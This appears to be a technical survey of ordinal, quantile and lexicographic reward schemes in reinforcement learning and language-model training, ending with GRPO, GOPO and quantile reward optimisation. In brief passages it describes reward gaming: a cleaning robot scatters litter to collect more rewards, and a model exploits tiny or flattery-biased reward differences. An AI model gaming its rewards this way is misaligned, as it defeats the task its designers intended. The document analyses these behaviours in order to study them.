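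The designer could add a bottom rank for emptying the bin. If the robot picks up one piece of litter each time it empties the bin, its chance of winning falls to 0.49, just enough to discourage it. But if it scatters three pieces each time, it gets three top rewards for every bottom one and wins with a probability of 0.73 again. With numerical rewards, the designer could subtract three points for that spill, but in an ordering it is already ranked last and can't be penalized further.

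The treatment that kills 40 per cent of patients is another case where a correct ranking of outcomes leads to the wrong behaviour. Zap and colleagues did not test their claim, since neither of their tasks offered an unintended way to earn rewards.

### How pairwise preferences form a cycle

Weng gives an example that is awkward for any pairwise rule. Recast in medical terms, it has five outcomes, from best to worst: healthy, improved, unchanged, disabled and dead. There are three drugs:

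- Drug R improves 51 per cent of patients and kills 49 per cent.
- Drug S leaves everyone unchanged.
- Drug T makes 49 per cent healthy and disables 51 per cent.

R beats S with probability 0.51, and S beats T with probability 0.51. But T beats R with probability 0.74. Each drug loses to another, so the pairwise rule has no best choice, even though the ranking of outcomes is consistent.

The Borda score avoids the deadlock by averaging. It gives T 0.61, S 0.50 and R 0.39, so O-MCTS would choose T. If the manufacturer withdrew R, however, only S and T would be left, and O-MCTS would choose S. The availability of a drug that it would not have used changes its choice between the other two. (Voting systems have the same weakness, which a later section takes up.)

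### Why the numbers come back

Weng asked which conditions a ranking would have to meet to behave sensibly over many rewards, such as the results of a whole group of patients. He describes each group only by how many times each outcome occurs, and proposes three conditions:

1. Any two groups can be compared, and the comparisons never form a cycle.
2. Adding the same outcome to both groups never changes which is better.
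3. Any advantage, repeated often enough, outweighs any fixed disadvantage.

He proves that a ranking meets all three conditions exactly when each outcome can be given a number so that the group with the higher total ranks higher. A designer who wants to avoid numbers must therefore give up one of the conditions. The pairwise rule violates the first. HO-UCB's priority for deaths violates the third, because no number of cures outweighs a death.

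Weng's own proposal keeps all three and derives the numbers from a reference point, such as a group of past patients. The reward for an outcome is the share of that group whose outcome was no better. If 10 per cent of past patients died, 70 per cent were unchanged and 20 per cent recovered, death gets a reward of 0.1, no change 0.8 and recovery 1. Relative to no change, one death then counts as much as three and a half cures. The treatment that cures 60 per cent of patients and kills 40 per cent scores 0.64, against 0.80 for leaving patients untreated.

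The CDF reward works in this way, with recent games as the reference group. A different group of patients would change the exchange rate, just as a different window of games does. Weng suggests using an existing policy as the reference, such as the recorded games of a good human player. This gives a reason for the numbers, but he concedes that it only moves the difficulty from setting rewards to choosing a reference point.

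### Judging a lottery by one of its quantiles

Weng instead compares lotteries by a quantile, a fixed place in the ranked list of possible results. The median is the middle place, and the 10th percentile is roughly the outcome that a patient matches or exceeds nine times out of ten. Finding a quantile requires only that the outcomes be ranked, so the designer supplies a percentage instead of rewards.

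The chosen percentile determines how the options rank. The treatment that cures 60 per cent of patients is better than no treatment at the median, where its result is a cure, but worse at the 10th percentile, where its result is a death. Similarly, move B is better at the median, move A is better at the 15th percentile, and they tie at the 5th, where both results are losses.

A designer may find it easier to choose a percentage than an exchange rate, because the percentage is roughly the share of deaths they would accept. But a quantile doesn't reflect how results are distributed on either side of it. Judged by the 10th percentile, a treatment that kills 4 per cent of patients and cures the rest is no better than one that kills 9 per cent and cures the rest. Weng suggests breaking such ties by maximising the share of results above the quantile, but that doesn't help here, because the result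 at the quantile is a cure for both treatments and no result is better than that.

Quantiles also violate Weng's second condition. This causes trouble when a program has to plan several steps ahead, because the right choice for a patient can depend on what might have happened earlier. In his example, one policy cures 52 per cent of patients and kills the rest, while another leaves 62 per cent unchanged and kills the rest. The first has the better median. If only half of all patients reach this choice, and 60 per cent of the others die while 40 per cent remain unchanged, the ranking reverses. Over all patients, the median outcome is then death under the first policy and no change under the second.

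Weng proves that if the starting state is fixed, there is still an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state, and he shows how to find it with linear programming. In *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016) later proposed an algorithm for tasks of limited or unlimited length and tested it on random problems and data centre control.

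### Markov decision contests

Another response to cycles is to accept them and look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem a Markov decision contest. Each outcome is a state and the action the program takes there. The designer gives every pair of outcomes a preference margin, a number that is positive if the first is better and changes sign if the two are swapped.

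The best policy may have to choose at random, as in rock-paper-scissors. With the three drugs, if every better outcome wins by the same margin, the best policy gives S to 92 per cent of patients and R and T to about 4 per cent each. No other policy beats it by the pairwise rule. But a hospital would be unlikely to want to give anyone R, which kills almost half of those who take it.

A designer can prevent this by giving deaths a larger margin, because preference margins express size as well as order. Colaço Carr and colleagues interpret a margin as the amount of utility someone would trade to get one outcome instead of the other. Ordinary rewards are a special case in which each margin is the difference between two rewards. The contest can therefore express preferences that no reward can, including cycles, but the designer must specify more numbers than a reward requires.

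Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that, in such contests, a policy that picks actions at random, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state, can do as well as any policy that uses the whole past. They also prove that a computer can find an optimal policy exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem with 20 states and three actions, the obvious method of comparing every policy that picks one action per state would have to check about 3.5 billion policies. Their linear program has 81 variables and 141 constraints.

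These results require that, under any fixed policy, the program eventually moves among the same set of states wherever it starts. A model of one patient breaks this condition if both death and recovery are permanent, but a model of a clinic that moves on to the next patient can meet it.

For problems too large to solve exactly, Colaço Carr and colleagues propose Hedged Policy Iteration. In each round, the algorithm compares the consequences of each available action with those of the policy's typical behaviour and makes the better actions more likely. After the last round, it returns an average of the policies from all rounds. The averaged policy's largest possible average loss to a rival is at most proportional to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving that bound takes four times as many rounds.

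They tested a neural-network version on 13 simulated robot tasks, most of which ran for 2,048 steps. In 11 of the tasks, they calculated the margins from ordinary numerical rewards, so those tests measure how efficiently the algorithm learns but not what it can do with preferences that no reward can express. The other two tasks used preferences that can form cycles. In one, a walking robot's state was preferred to another if it was better on two of three features.

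Colaço Carr and colleagues conclude that their algorithm learns significantly more efficiently than SPPO, an earlier method for pairwise preferences. As evidence, they report that its confidence interval was above SPPO's or overlapped with it in 12 of the 13 tasks. Intervals can overlap when there is no difference, so this count alone shows only that the algorithm was rarely clearly worse than SPPO.

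## Strict priority between objectives in reinforcement learning

HO-UCB put deaths first, but it chose one treatment at a time and observed one outcome for each choice. In a task with many steps, a learner needs to give the same priority to expected totals. It maximises the first objective's expected value and uses the second only to choose among policies that are best, or nearly best, on the first. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that becomes unsafe with probability 0.1 each time it leaves certain states. The agent takes the safer route even if another yields more reward, and uses reward to choose between routes only when they are equally safe.

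In practice, a lot depends on what counts as "nearly best", or how far below its best value a higher-priority objective may fall so that the learner can improve a lower-priority one. This allowance is usually called slack.

### One table of values for each objective

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) adapt Q-learning by keeping a separate table of estimated future rewards for each objective. To choose an action, their learner

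1. drops every action whose estimate for the first objective is more than τ below the best one, where τ is the slack
2. repeats this with the second objective among the remaining actions, then with the third, and so on
3. picks at random from whatever is left.

When the learner updates the second table, it counts future rewards only from actions that also pass the first filter. Otherwise, the table would include rewards that the learner could collect only by neglecting the first objective.

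Skalse and colleagues prove that this method reaches a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the learner keeps trying all of them, and τ is positive but smaller than the gap between any two actions' true values. The last condition presumably excludes gaps of zero, because otherwise it would fail whenever two actions tie, which is when the second objective matters. A designer usually can't know the smallest nonzero gap before training.

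If the slack τ is larger than this, the first objective can fall at most τ/(1 − d) below its best value, where d is the discount factor, because the learner can give up as much as τ at every step. With d at 0.99, that limit is 100τ. A similar limit holds for the second objective but not for the third, since a slightly different choice on the first two can lead to an action with any value on the third.

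Shrinking the slack τ during training can also fail. If τ shrinks faster than the errors in the estimates, the learner may keep treating two tied actions as different and never use the second objective to choose between them. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend shrinking τ very slowly.

### A weight that the algorithm adjusts

Their other family of algorithms changes the policy's parameters θ directly. If K₁ and K₂ are the policy's expected values on the two objectives and k₁ is the value that training has reached on the first, the learner tries to

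maximise K₂(θ) while keeping K₁(θ) ≥ k₁ − τ

The algorithm maximises K₂ + λ(K₁ − k₁ + τ). The multiplier λ grows while K₁ is below its limit, k₁ − τ, and shrinks, though never below zero, while K₁ is above it. The learner therefore still trains on a weighted sum, but the algorithm finds the weight. The designer chooses τ and several learning rates, which must make the learner respond more slowly to the second objective than to the first.

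The same slack can affect table-based and policy-based learners differently. Suppose the first objective is the chance of winning, and the learner must choose between moves A and B, which win with probability 0.9 and 0.8. With a slack of 0.02, the table-based learner always plays A, and with a slack of 0.1 or more it always plays B. A policy-based learner with a fixed slack of 0.02 can play B a fifth of the time, which lowers its chance of winning to 0.88 and raises its average margin from 0.8 to 3.8 points.

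### Safety first in three simulated tasks

Skalse and colleagues first measured training time on random problems with 256 or 512 states and four actions, and found that it grew more slowly than the number of objectives.

They then gave their learners three tasks in which the first objective was to minimise a safety cost and the second was to maximise reward. They compared three learners with three algorithms that maximise reward within a limit on cost. One of the learners was value-based and used a neural network instead of a table, and the other two were policy-based. They trained each algorithm ten times on each task.

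| Task | Safety cost | Reward | Results of the lexicographic learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Leaving the safe region | Keeping the pole high | All fairly safe; the value-based learner earned the most reward among the safer algorithms, the policy-based ones the least |
| Crossing a grid | Entering unsafe squares | Reaching the goal quickly | The value-based learner was the safest of all but earned nothing; the policy-based ones earned the most |
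| Driving through a busy intersection | 1 per collision | 10 for arriving | About as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but more reward |

The rival algorithms needed a limit for each task, such as a cost of at most 10 in the cart task and at most 5 in the grid task. The lexicographic learners needed no such limits, which is useful when nobody knows how much safety is possible. But Skalse and colleagues did adjust the value-based learner's slack by task, setting it at 0.1 per cent of the best value in the cart task and 5 per cent in the other two. When they set the slack in the cart task as an absolute amount and varied it between 0 and 1, performance changed gradually.

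On the grid, the value-based learner mostly stayed near the start, which may be the right behaviour under strict priority. Each step had a 10 per cent chance of pushing the agent in a random direction, so if every route to the goal passed close to an unsafe square, staying put would be safer than taking any of them. A percentage slack wouldn't help much, because 5 per cent of an expected cost near zero is also near zero.

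Skalse and colleagues say their learners failed gracefully in the driving task, since they still improved on the second objective when the first proved too hard. This description is generous. The car arrived more often but still crashed about as often as a random driver, so a designer who put safety first might prefer a learner that stopped.

### Why thresholds break the Bellman equation

A threshold is an absolute version of slack, such as "within 30 minutes" instead of "at most 20 per cent slower than the fastest route". Once the first objective reaches its threshold, the learner ignores further gains in it. With a threshold of 0.75 on the chance of winning, moves A and B both pass, and the learner plays B because it has the larger margin. With a threshold of 0.85 or 0.95, it plays A.

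Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, show why Q-learning handles strict priority between objectives badly. Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which values an action for each objective as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action for that same objective. But a learner with a generous slack may later take an action that is only good enough for the first objective, so its estimates describe a policy that it doesn't follow.

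Their example is a small maze. The first objective is to reach a goal that gives a reward of R, and the second is to avoid bad tiles. The direct route takes two moves but crosses a bad tile, while a detour takes four. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route is worth 0.9R at the start and the detour 0.729R, so the learner needs a slack of at least 0.171R to take the detour.

At the last step of the detour, the agent can enter the goal or bump into the wall and stay where it is. Entering is worth R, and bumping is worth 0.9R, assuming the agent enters on the next move. Only a slack below 0.1R rules out bumping. With a slack of 0.171R, both moves pass the filter, and neither touches a bad tile, so the agent can keep bumping into the wall and never reach the goal. No single slack works in this maze unless the discount factor is below about 0.62, which is far lower than usual.

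An absolute threshold fails in the same maze. Discounting puts most actions below the threshold, so the agent attends only to the first objective. Without discounting, every action has the same value, and the agent has no reason to reach the goal.

Tercan and Prabhu also tried calculating the first objective's value from the action the learner would actually take, which led to an endless cycle. Once the learner prefers bumping into the wall, the estimated value of bumping falls, so the filter rejects it. The learner then plans to enter the goal, the value of bumping rises again, and the filter accepts it again.

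The very small slack that Skalse and colleagues require avoids these problems, but it also rules out a deliberate sacrifice such as the detour.

### Following gradients without losing ground

Tercan and Prabhu solve this by training the policy directly, without estimating the values of best actions. They calculate a separate gradient for each objective, which is the direction that improves it fastest. Their algorithm works on the most important objective still below its threshold, and adjusts the direction of each step to avoid harming more important objectives.

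Suppose the first objective, already satisfied, improves to the east, and the second improves to the north-west. A simple method would go due north, the direction closest to north-west that doesn't lead away from east. But a step due north can still lower the first objective, because that objective is flat in that direction only for an infinitely small step. Tercan and Prabhu therefore add a safety angle Δ. With Δ at 10 degrees, the step goes 10 degrees east of north.

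The algorithm was tested on two mazes with ten training runs each. When the first objective was to avoid bad tiles and the second was to finish quickly, seven runs found a policy that succeeded in 90 of 100 episodes. When the first objective was to reach the goal and the second was to avoid bad tiles, only four did. In a third task with six objectives, the algorithm needed the right Δ, and the simple method without a safety angle failed. So the algorithm can solve problems that Q-learning can't, but not reliably, and it adds another setting to which the results are sensitive.

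Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed *LPPG-RL* to avoid thresholds tuned to the scale of the rewards, which they say earlier methods need. Their algorithm considers only update directions that don't reduce any higher-priority objective, with slack set to 0 by default, and picks the one closest to the lowest-priority objective's gradient. They find this direction with an iterative method that was up to 20 times as fast as general-purpose solvers.

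With zero slack, training can stop altogether, because sometimes every possible update would harm at least one objective. Before each update, the algorithm picks a random number N and considers only the N most important objectives. If every update would harm one of these, it drops the least important and tries again. Qiu and colleagues report that the algorithm outperformed the methods of Skalse and colleagues and of Tercan and Prabhu on a two-dimensional navigation task.

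Their guarantee of steady improvement holds only if each step stays within a size limit, which depends on how much the step improves each objective. When the second objective conflicts with the first, the algorithm usually chooses a direction that is exactly flat for the first, so the limit is zero. Any nonzero step could then lower the first objective slightly, which is the problem that Tercan and Prabhu's safety angle addresses.

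### What slack buys

Strict priority has a serious drawback when outcomes are uncertain, because no gain in the second objective can justify any expected loss in the first. Shakerinava and colleagues adopt an axiom of this kind for critically unsafe outcomes, under which any plan with a chance of such an outcome, however small, ranks below every plan with none. If all the available plans carry slightly different risks, the learner picks the least risky one regardless of the second objective.

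Noise has much the same effect even when two actions are equally good. Suppose two moves both win 90 per cent of the time, and the learner tries each in 1,000 games. They will win the same number of games only about 3 per cent of the time. Otherwise, a learner without slack chooses the move that happened to win more and ignores the margin. A slack of 0.03 would treat the moves as tied more than 97 per cent of the time, but it would also let the learner accept a real loss of three percentage points.

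Slack is therefore another hand-set number that determines the trade-off. With a weight, the learner gives up more of the first objective only for a larger gain in the second, whereas slack lets it give up the full permitted amount for a tiny gain. With a slack of 0.03, it would give up three percentage points of its chance of winning to raise the average margin by a tenth of a point.

Slack can also make the learner's choice depend on options it doesn't take. Suppose three moves win with probability 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, and have average margins of 1, 5 and 9 points. With a slack of 0.03, the first two pass the filter and the learner picks the second. If the first becomes unavailable, the third also passes and the learner picks it instead. A threshold avoids this inconsistency because it doesn't depend on the best available option.

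### How small a weight would have to be

A designer can also get strict priority from an ordinary weighted reward if the weight is small enough. Take the reward from the first section, which gives the winner 1 + γm and the loser the negative. A policy that wins with probability w and has an average margin of m̄, counting losses as negative, has an expected reward of

2w − 1 + γm̄

Suppose that any two policies' chances of winning are either equal or at least δ apart, and that every margin lies between −M and M. The policy that wins more often then scores at least 2δ higher on the first part of the formula and at most 2γM lower on the second, so it ranks higher whenever γ is below δ/M.

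For moves A and B, δ is 0.1 and M is 20, so any γ below 0.005 is enough. This limit is cautious, and the actual switch comes at 1/75 (about 0.0133), because the average margins of A and B differ by only 15 points, not the 40 the formula allows for.

If a program can choose between A and B at random, two policies can have arbitrarily close chances of winning, so no single δ works for every pair. A small weight still makes the correct policy the best one, because a mixture of A and B can't have a higher expected reward than the better of the two. With only these two moves, expected reward also ranks every mixture correctly, because playing B more often lowers both the chance of winning and the expected reward. Adding a third move can make the ranking wrong. Suppose move C wins by 1 point with probability 0.8 and otherwise loses by 1. A policy that plays A a tenth of the time and C otherwise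 wins 81 per cent of its games, against 80 per cent for B, so it should rank higher. But with γ at 0.004, its expected reward is 0.622, against 0.663 for B.

The more serious problem is that the second objective barely affects the reward. On a full-sized Go board, margins can reach about 370 points. If chances of winning can differ by as little as 0.001, γ has to be below about 0.0000027. If two moves both win 90 per cent of the time, but one has an average margin 10 points higher, their expected rewards differ by only 0.000027. Wins and losses give the reward from a single game a standard deviation of about 0.6. The learner would need about four billion games with each move to make the difference twice its standard error.

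A lexicographic learner can detect the same difference much more easily than a learner that uses tiny weights, because it estimates the margin separately. If margins typically vary by 20 points from game to game, it would need about 32 games with each move. But it would still need about 720,000 games with each move to distinguish a tie from a difference of 0.001 in the chance of winning, unless the designer allowed more slack.

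Building priorities into a single reward is also easy to get wrong. Tercan and Prabhu describe a driver who wants the most enjoyable trip within a budget for tolls. One of their solutions subtracts a constant from the reward of any trip that exceeds the budget. They say this guarantees the right order if the constant is larger than the most enjoyment a trip could offer. But that order applies only to finished trips. If the most a trip can offer is 100 and the constant is 101, a plan that overspends one time in ten loses only about 10 on average, which a more enjoyable route could make up. The constant would have to be many times larger to give the budget strict priority under uncertainty.

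The reward in *EvoIdeator* (2026), a system that trains a language model to write research ideas, can rank finished ideas in the wrong order, although the paper calls it lexicographic. The system scores each idea 0 or 1 on each of five primary and four secondary criteria. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of criteria it meets. An idea that meets all five primary criteria therefore gets at most 5, while one that meets only three, plus all four secondary ones, gets 7.

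### When no number can represent the ordering

The limit δ/M falls to zero as the possible values of the first objective get closer together. In the 1950s, the economist Gérard Debreu showed that when those values can be any real numbers, no assignment of one real number to each outcome can represent a lexicographic ordering of pairs, even if the outcomes involve no chance.

To see why, suppose such an assignment exists. For every real number x, the pair (x, 1) ranks above (x, 0), so there must be a gap between the numbers assigned to them. The gaps for different values of x can't overlap, because every pair that starts with a larger x ranks higher. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so every real number x would have its own fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such assignment exists.

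The problem doesn't arise when there are finitely many outcomes, because the designer can number them from worst to best. A game of Go has finitely many possible results and margins, and a computer can store only finitely many different numbers, so a designer can write a reward that ranks finished games lexicographically despite Debreu's result. When ranking policies by their expected values, the practical obstacle is how small the weight has to be.

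### Balanced play in deterministic games

Strict priority is much easier to use when the first objective is a yes-or-no question and the game involves no chance. In *Minibal*, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026) wanted a strong program that could give weaker players a close game. Their first version aimed for a final score as close to zero as possible. The second put not losing first and keeping the score close to zero second. If it predicted a loss, it aimed for a narrow one.

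They tested both versions on seven board games, including chess and international draughts. For each game, they trained 40 networks to evaluate positions, then matched the 20 strongest against early versions of the 20 weakest, with 800 games per method. Both sides searched ahead with minimax, which assumes each player will make its best reply. The table gives the results when the balancing program had 20 seconds per move. The last column is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so 0 means perfect balance.

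| Aim of the stronger program | Wins | Draws | Losses | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 94.77% | 3.14% | 2.09% | 92.68 |
| Keep the score close to zero | About 0.5% | 30.05% | 69.45% | −68.95 |
| Do not lose, then keep the score close to zero | 21.45% | 54.14% | 24.41% | −2.96 |

(The paper gives the middle program's wins as 1.19 per cent, but the three percentages then add up to more than 100. A figure of 0.5 also fits the last column.)

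The first version treats a one-point loss as equal to a one-point win. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave suspect that it too often entered slightly losing positions, which gave even weak opponents many chances to win. The second version avoids such positions if it can. It doesn't need slack, because many moves tie on whether they lead to an expected loss, and the closeness of the score can then break those ties.

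The second version still lost about 24 per cent of its games, compared with 2 per cent for the program that simply played to win. The second version chooses the narrowest advantage it can find, so a small error in its evaluation can turn an expected win into a loss. Narrow advantages suited Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, who wanted balanced results, but a designer whose first priority was not losing would want a safer lead. When they made the program always take a win that its search had proved, the balance moved from −2.96 to 9.82.

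The improvement came from ranking the outcomes differently, not from replacing a numerical score with an ordering. Minimax only compares values and never averages them, so a single score with the same ranking would lead to the same choices. For example, the designer could score a loss by s points as −s, and a draw or a win by s points as M + 1 − s, where M is the largest possible margin.

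## Language models trained on the rank of each answer

Unlike a game of Go, a summary or a chat reply has no final score. Developers of language models therefore ask people which of two answers is better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score. Under the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, if two scores differ by d, a person will prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A difference of 0.01 gives a probability just above 50 per cent, and a difference of 4 gives about 98 per cent.

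People only rank the two answers in each pair, but the reward model returns a scalar reward for each answer. A training algorithm can use the size of those rewards or only their order.

### Standardised scores in GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical problems, uses the size. For each prompt, it

1. has the language model write a group of answers
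2. gets a reward for each one, from a reward model or from a check of whether the answer is correct
3. subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation
4. makes every word of an answer more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The number from step 3 is the answer's advantage, and its size determines how strongly the update changes the answer's probability. GRPO also limits the size of each update and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

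Standardising already discards some information. A group with scores from 5.00 to 5.03 has as much influence as one with scores from 1 to 9, because standardising divides each group's scores by that group's spread. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that with only two answers, GRPO uses only their order, because the better one always gets +1 and the other −1. In larger groups, the relative gaps between scores still matter.

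### Evenly spaced ranks in GOPO

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replace the standardised scores with ranks. (GOPO stands for Group Ordinal Policy Optimization.) The best answer in a group of G gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them:

advantage = 2 − 4(rank − 1)/(G − 1)

The rest of the algorithm is the same as in GRPO. Choi and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on comparisons is better at ordering answers than at measuring how much better one answer is than another.

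An invented group of four answers shows the difference.

| Score | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | −0.58 | −2 |
| 5.01 | −0.58 | −0.67 |
| 5.02 | −0.57 | 0.67 |
| 9.00 | 1.73 | 2 |

As with evolution strategies, an outlier makes the other answers' standardised scores almost indistinguishable, while their ranks remain distinct. But if the reward model scored an answer 9.00 by mistake, GOPO still reinforces that answer as much as possible.

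GOPO also treats the step from 5.01 to 5.02 as equal to the step from 5.02 to 9.00. The answer that scores 5.02 gets a positive advantage, although it is barely better than the two below it. If such small differences are pure noise, each of the three low-scoring answers is equally likely to rank first, second or last among them, so each gets −0.67 on average, while the best answer gets 2. GRPO's advantages of −0.58 and 1.73 have the same ratio. Ranking the low-scoring answers then adds noise to training but does not push it in a wrong direction. Small differences do more harm if they are systematic. A reward model that slightly favours flattering answers would repeatedly score them higher, and GOPO would treat this slight preference as a full step in quality.

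GRPO has a similar weakness when all the scores in a group are close together. *Pref-GRPO*, a 2025 paper on image generation, explains that dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns tiny differences into large advantages, and the model learns to exploit them. It calls this the "illusory advantage". If the top score in the example were 5.03, GRPO would give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, which are GOPO's advantages divided by about 1.5.

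A GOPO advantage is also a rescaled win rate. An answer that beats a share w of the other answers in its group has an advantage of 4w − 2. This resembles the CDF reward from the opposition game, except that each answer is compared with the rest of its group instead of with recent games. Gao and colleagues show that when the reward is a win rate within the group, the total reward is constant, so one answer can gain only what the others lose, and samples from the same model compete with each other during training.

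The even spacing between ranks is also a choice. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) includes a comparison method that replaces ranks with quantiles of a bell curve. For four answers, a common version gives about −1.15, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.15, so the gap between the best and second-best answers is larger than the gap between the second and third.

### GOPO against GRPO

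Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarising posts, chatting and following instructions. Each training step used 128 prompts with eight answers each. For summaries and chat, they had GPT-5 compare the GOPO model's answers with the GRPO model's after the same number of steps. GPT-5 chose a winner on each of five criteria, such as correctness and coherence, and the majority determined the overall winner.

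The table summarises their results at eight or ten points during training and at three levels of randomness in the models' choice of words. The averages and counts are calculated from their published win rates.

| Model and task | Average win rate of GOPO | Range | Win rates below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, summaries | 0.55 | 0.51–0.62 | 0 of 30 |
| 4B, summaries | 0.53 | 0.46–0.60 | 5 of 30 |
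| 8B, summaries | 0.57 | 0.52–0.61 | 0 of 24 |
| 1.7B, chat | 0.51 | 0.47–0.57 | 8 of 30 |
| 4B, chat | 0.53 | 0.47–0.60 | 4 of 30 |
| 8B, chat | 0.53 | 0.46–0.59 | 5 of 24 |

GOPO usually won, but by a small margin. Choi and colleagues say that the GOPO model is guaranteed to tie or win whenever training stops. That claim is too strong, because 22 of the 168 win rates are below 0.5. With the 4B model's summaries, GOPO won about 56 per cent of comparisons over the first four checkpoints and only 50 per cent over the last three. This would be consistent with GOPO learning faster but reaching the same quality in the end. The 8B chat model shows the opposite pattern, with its best results near the end of training.

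The clearer result is that GOPO improved faster than GRPO. Choi and colleagues tracked the average score that the reward model gave to answers on new prompts. On summaries, GOPO reached GRPO's best score at step 100 of 200 with the 8B model and at step 250 of 500 with the 1.7B model. With the 8B chat model, it did so at step 125 of 200. GPT-5 judged these earlier GOPO models about equal to the final GRPO models, with win rates of 0.50 to 0.53. GOPO's faster rise in average score is striking because only GRPO uses the scores themselves.

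The 1.7B GOPO model also reached higher scores earlier on the instruction-following test, which a program can partly check with rules such as "use no commas".

### Better ranking or larger steps

GOPO's advantages are larger than GRPO's, so some of the speed-up may have nothing to do with ranking. The average squared advantage is always 1 in GRPO, unless all the scores are equal. In GOPO it is

4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

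which is about 1.7 for groups of eight. Choi and colleagues show that the squared size of the random part of the gradient grows by the same factor. The advantages themselves are typically about 1.3 times as large, which is the square root of 1.7. When the scores in a group of eight happen to be evenly spaced, GOPO is exactly GRPO with every advantage multiplied by 1.3.

Raising GRPO's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, could have a similar effect. Choi and colleagues give a single learning rate of one millionth and do not report tuning it separately for the two methods. If GRPO's learning rate was too low for these tasks, any method with larger advantages would have looked better.

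Larger steps alone probably don't explain the whole speed-up. If GOPO simply moved 1.3 times as far along the same path, it would need about 76 per cent as many steps as GRPO, but Choi and colleagues found that it needed only half as many on summaries. In practice, many developers train with an optimiser called Adam, which largely cancels any constant factor in the gradient. Larger advantages would still make the KL penalty count for less, so the model could move further from where it started. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers a group in which every answer is correct and shows that the advantage of each correct answer rises as more artificial failures are added. However, the paper warns that a larger advantage doesn't by itself lead to better performance.

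Choi and colleagues report that KL divergence grew faster under GOPO, so at the same step their GOPO models had moved further from the original model. They attribute this to the larger gradients. A fairer test would multiply GRPO's advantages by 1.3, tune both learning rates, or compare the models at the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues compared models at the same KL divergence for a different method, and its gains remained. Until someone does the same for GOPO, it is unknown how much of its speed comes from ranking.

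### Jokes ranked by another model

*HumorGen* (2026) reports a separate test in which ranks did worse than standardised ratings. For each of 1,200 prompts, language models wrote 24 jokes, and another model judged every pair and gave each joke a rating. The joke-writing model then learned to imitate the jokes, with more weight on those with higher advantages. The advantages were standardised ratings in one version and ranks evenly spaced from −1 to 1 in the other.

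A judge compared the trained models on 50 headlines. The version trained on standardised ratings scored 1,093 and the version trained on ranks scored 955, a difference well outside the margin of error. The paper concludes that ranking discards information about how much funnier one joke is than another. When versions were trained to write out their reasoning before the joke, the scores were 957 and 950, which are not clearly different.

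As in the GOPO experiments, switching to ranks also changed the spread of the advantages, but here it narrowed the spread instead of widening it. The ranks had a standard deviation of 0.60, against 1.0 for the standardised ratings. A joke's weight was proportional to e raised to the power of its advantage, so the ranked version put less emphasis on the best jokes. Its best-ranked joke had 7.4 times the weight of the worst, while with standardised ratings, a joke two standard deviations above the average had 20 times the weight of a joke one standard deviation below the average. Using GOPO's range of −2 to 2 would have raised the ranked version's ratio between best and worst to 55.

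This formula gives every joke a positive weight, so the model learned to imitate all of them to some extent. That conflicts with *HumorGen*, which also says the result was poor because ranks penalised good jokes to keep the advantages symmetrical. The test also differs from GOPO in that the model learned from a fixed collection of jokes, never from new ones it wrote.

### Quantiles of a reference model

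In GOPO, each answer's rivals improve as the model does. An alternative is to compare answers with those of a fixed reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses the same kind of reward as Weng, which is the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher than the answer being rewarded.

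They chose this reward because it solves a mathematical problem. The usual aim in training a language model is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, where β is a hyperparameter. The best policy for this aim has a known formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of giving answer y, and R(y) is the reward. The formula makes answers with high rewards more likely. Z is the normalising constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and calculating it requires averaging exp(R/β) over all the answers the reference model could give.

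Estimating Z by averaging over a sample of answers doesn't work well with raw scores, because a few rare answers with very high scores dominate the average. Matrenok and colleagues estimate that if the scores follow a standard bell curve and β is 0.1, a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoids the problem by training on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels when DPO compares them.

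With quantile rewards, a designer can calculate Z exactly. By definition, a tenth of the reference model's answers are in its lowest tenth, another tenth are in the next, and so on. The rewards of the reference model's answers are therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the raw scores look like, as long as few of them tie. The average becomes a simple integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

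This is the same number for every prompt. With β at 0.1, it is about 2,203. The formula then gives the ideal probability of any single answer:

| Quantile reward | exp(R/β) | Ideal probability, relative to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22,026 | 10 times |
| 0.9 | 8,103 | 3.7 times |
| 0.77 | 2,208 | About the same |
| 0.5 | 148 | 0.067 times |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0005 times |

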